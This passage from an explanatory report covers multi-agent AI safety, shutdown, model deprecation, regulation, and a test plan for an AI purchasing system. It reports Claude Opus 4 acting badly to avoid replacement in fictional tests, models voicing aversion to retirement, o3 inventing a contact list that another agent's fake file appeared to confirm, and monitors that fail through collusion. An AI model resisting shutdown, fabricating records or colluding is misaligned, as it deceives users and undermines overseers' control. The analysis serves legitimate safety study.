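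The news task sets up a similar conflict. Agents write a program that picks 50 of 90 articles, and the selection should reach five million views with at most 5% misinformation. The 50 most-viewed articles reach only 4.3 million views, and 72% of them are misinformation. Only 45 of the 90 articles are free of misinformation, so any selection of 50 contains at least 10% misinformation.

In the single-agent runs, one coder did everything. In the teams, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and handed them to eight coders, who shared a folder but could not message one another. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

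On the sepsis task, programs by Mythos Preview teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than programs by a single instance. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17. Nobody could have predicted a team's behaviour from the single instance's score or from the gap on the other task.

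The researchers then changed the teams. In one arrangement, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and free to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements before dividing the work. The table gives the average gains in percentage points over the ordinary team, across all five models.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain in news safety score |
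|---|---|---|
| One instance, no team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy. The lead alone worked very well on the sepsis task but hardly at all on the news task. Having coders review each other's modules did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, which suggests that it matters whether the job belongs to someone in particular.

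Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, had noticed that it was missing patients, and had tried to fix it. Teams tended to do less of each. After the researchers allowed for these behaviours, the single instance's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The safety document seems to have worked differently, since it made the coders' individual decisions more cautious but did not lead to more testing.

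Developers usually want a coder to stay within its assigned task, so these coders were not simply misbehaving. Each completed its module properly, but none was assigned to make the whole program safe.

The evidence that the arrangement of the team caused the gap is strong, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because they only observed who tested and who fixed. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support each judgment with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results, but at best a partial explanation of the news results.

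On ten consulting jobs, from managing factory waste to getting around sanctions, teams of eleven or twelve Opus 4.1 instances again wrote less ethical proposals than one instance did. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single instance's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps. These scores leave out runs that produced no proposal, including 124 of 150 runs in one case. If some of those instances declined an unethical job, the comparison missed their most ethical response. All five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models might respond differently.

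The company could apply the main finding by giving one instance responsibility for the whole order, with the power to stop it before payment. Otherwise, a price reviewer that found signs of fraud might leave the matter to the supplier reviewer, whose job it seems to be.

### What shutdown ends

Shutdown tests depend on how we count agents in a more basic way, because people can stop an AI system in several ways, and each ends a different candidate for the agent. The table uses some of the views that Beckmann and Butlin compare and adds the whole system as a candidate.

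| Action | The agent is the model | The agent is one instance | The agent is a thread that can change models | The agent is the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing one conversation | It runs on elsewhere | It ends | It ends | It continues |
| Moving the conversation to a new model | It runs on elsewhere | It ends | It continues | It continues with a new part |
| Retiring the model but storing its weights | It stops, but could run again | It stops | It can move to another model | It can move to another model |
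| Deleting every copy of the weights | It can never run again | It ends | It can move to another model | It can move to another model |
| Stopping the scaffold | It runs on elsewhere | It usually stops | It stops until someone resumes it | It ends, unless someone restarts it |

Some machines would avoid the problem. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) describes a robot whose hardware holds its long-term memory, does all its thinking, serves no other system, and has no backup. Switching off this robot and destroying the hardware would end every candidate except the model's design. Language models are at the other extreme, with billions of short-lived instances of one network.

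The difference matters for safety because a system with a goal may have reason to avoid being shut down. Arbel and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the entity being shut down is the one with the goal. Closing one conversation does little to obstruct a goal that other instances share, as with the seventeen Claudes in their story.

Anthropic already has a policy that favours one unit, the model. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. One reason was a set of fictional tests in which Claude Opus 4 faced replacement. It preferred to argue for its survival by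 ethical means, but behaved badly when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic's other reasons were users' attachment to particular models, research on old models, and the possibility that models have interests that matter morally.

Keeping a model's weights is different from keeping the model in use. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and it was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

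Arbel and colleagues object that preserving model weights will not have the desired effect if the real agents are instances, threads or swarms. They are partly right, because stored weights don't preserve a conversation or a composite system, which would also need its code, prompts and notes. But nobody could revive an instance without its model's weights, so keeping them is necessary for preserving several of the candidate agents, even where it isn't sufficient. The research benefit doesn't depend on how we count agents.

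Safety depends on which loss a system acts to prevent. Researchers could test this by running one shutdown scenario in eight versions, covering every combination of whether the weights survive, whether the conversation survives, and whether another system takes over the task. If resistance fell only when another system took over the task, promising to keep the weights would do little to reduce resistance. Researchers should also vary the identity the prompt assigns, since models readily adopt whichever one they are given.

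It is harder to decide what deserves moral consideration. *The Persona Selection Model* proposes the Assistant character rather than the network. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* calls this proposal practical because it doesn't require settling whether the character is conscious. Stored weights keep the ability to produce that character. But if two systems with the same character can be separate subjects, as *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* allows, running the weights again would create a new subject rather than bring back an old one.

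In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, Fiora Starlight (2026) objects to how companies retire models. Starlight reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so, and suspects that the newer ones have adapted in an unhealthy way. Starlight quotes Claude Opus 4 describing conversations becoming fewer and then stopping, which storing the weights would not prevent. Such statements are weak evidence of what a model is, but they suggest that a model's stated concern may be about whether it keeps running, not whether its weights are stored.

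Suppose staff halt the purchasing system's script in the middle of an order. The reviewers may still be running on the provider's servers, and the supplier may already have the order. Reid and colleagues recommend time limits on instances, a cap on how many can run, and recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it on to its subagents. The company should also cancel the system's permission to spend money. It can then check that every instance has stopped and that no new orders go out, without having to settle how many agents there were.

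### Models and systems in law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, applies to companies that develop "frontier models", defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later rounds of training. Arbel and colleagues explain that certain developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a frontier model evades the control of its developer or user.

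The duties fall on a developer, so nobody has to count agents to know who must comply. Applying the law to an incident is harder because, as Arbel and colleagues note, it doesn't specify how to attribute an evasion of control when a system spans millions of instances or starts subagents. The threshold also creates a gap, since the law covers a single instance of a frontier model but not ten thousand instances of a slightly smaller one, even if together they can do more.

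The EU AI Act covers both models and systems, and treats a model as a component that becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate those models, and the Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Separate rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies largely by their use. People must be able to oversee these systems and interrupt them, for example with a stop button.

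Under these definitions, the purchasing system would most naturally count as one AI system, and buying laptops is not among the high-risk uses. If the company used the same orchestrator, reviewers and script to shortlist job applicants, the high-risk rules would generally apply to the whole system. The stop button would have to halt that system, while the model kept running for other customers.

This division fits a system that one company controls, but fits less well when the buyer's system negotiates with a supplier's, because each company can test its own system while nobody tests the two together. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think it governs every agent in a system when a customer or supplier has quietly begun using its own agent.

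### A test plan for the purchasing system

The company could start by testing the parts separately. It should give each reviewer a few hundred proposals with known faults, mixed with sound ones, using the exact prompt, tools and notes the reviewer will have in service. It should run each proposal several times, because the same input can produce different votes, and record which faulty proposals each reviewer misses as well as how many. The script is easier to test because each of the three reviewers can only approve, reject or return something unreadable, so the company can try all 27 combinations.

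The company could test the links between the parts by delaying a vote, delivering one twice, removing the currency from a price, or having a supplier's website contradict the notes file. With a fixed form for proposals, the script could reject any proposal with an empty field before a reviewer had to guess what was missing.

The notes file needs particular attention. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The company could plant a false claim in its notes file, such as a discount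 no supplier had offered, and see whether later orders relied on it. Recording the source of every note would make such claims easier to catch.

The company should then run the whole system in a test environment with imitation suppliers, some of them represented by AI agents. It should let the notes file build up over many orders, because some problems appear only after a while. It should measure results that matter to it, such as money lost, rules broken and good offers refused. Following Srinivasan and colleagues, it should also run the same orders through a single instance that does all the checks, and through a version with a named safety lead. If the single instance does as well, the company may not need a panel. At this stage the company should also run a shutdown test in the middle of an order, and the replacement tests that locate the source of a preference.

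The number of trials is easy to get wrong. If 300 independent orders produce no serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But orders that share a notes file are not independent. If the company ran ten sequences of thirty orders and no false note took hold in any of them, it would have ten trials of that problem, not 300. It could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 26% of sequences have the problem.

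An employee who approves large orders is part of the system too. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the approval queue at the normal workload and measuring how many the employee catches. An employee who catches nearly all of them with an hour to spare but few on a busy day needs a shorter queue. Small orders that the company can cancel could go through automatically, which would give the employee more time for orders it can't cancel. The employee also needs the authority to stop the system, or the approval is a formality.

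When the model's maker releases a new version, the old results may no longer apply. Zhu and colleagues recommend running the same candidates under both versions of a benchmark when it changes, to see whether the scores remain comparable. The company could similarly run one set of orders through the system with the old model and then with the new one. If the only change is a slight shift in the average, a short test may do. If the system starts failing on orders it used to handle, the company should test it again as a new system.

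### Assessing risk without a count

Almost none of this plan requires the company to decide how many agents it has. One could therefore object that the question is a distraction, since insurers don't need to count agents to estimate how often such systems cause losses.

The objection is largely right about systems like this one. Srinivasan and colleagues measured the gap between teams and single instances, and found a remedy, without deciding whether a team is an agent. Spending limits, logs and time limits also work however many agents there are. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach, 2026), written with Harry Law, goes further and treats AI safety as increasingly a question about complex systems. It imagines a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but ten carry on and return with a catch, so fewer may turn back next time. An assessor can study how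 such incentives spread without asking whether the fleet has a mind of its own.

Testers need to draw a boundary around what they are testing, but doing so does not commit them to a claim about agency. The company can test its four instances and script as one system, just as an engineer can test a bridge as a unit.

The objection fails where a risk depends on how a system will respond to the controls. A record of past failures is a good guide if preventing one kind of failure doesn't change how often the others occur. But if something in the system is pursuing a result, closing one route may lead it to find another, and the old failure rates will be too low for the routes that remain. The assessor then needs to know what has the goal, which the replacement tests can help to show. Counting agents also matters for safeguards in which one instance checks another, since these fail if the two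 collude. The company with the purchasing system can mostly ignore these possibilities, because the system has little memory between orders and few ways to act, but a company can't ignore them if its system runs for months, starts its own subagents and rewrites its own instructions.
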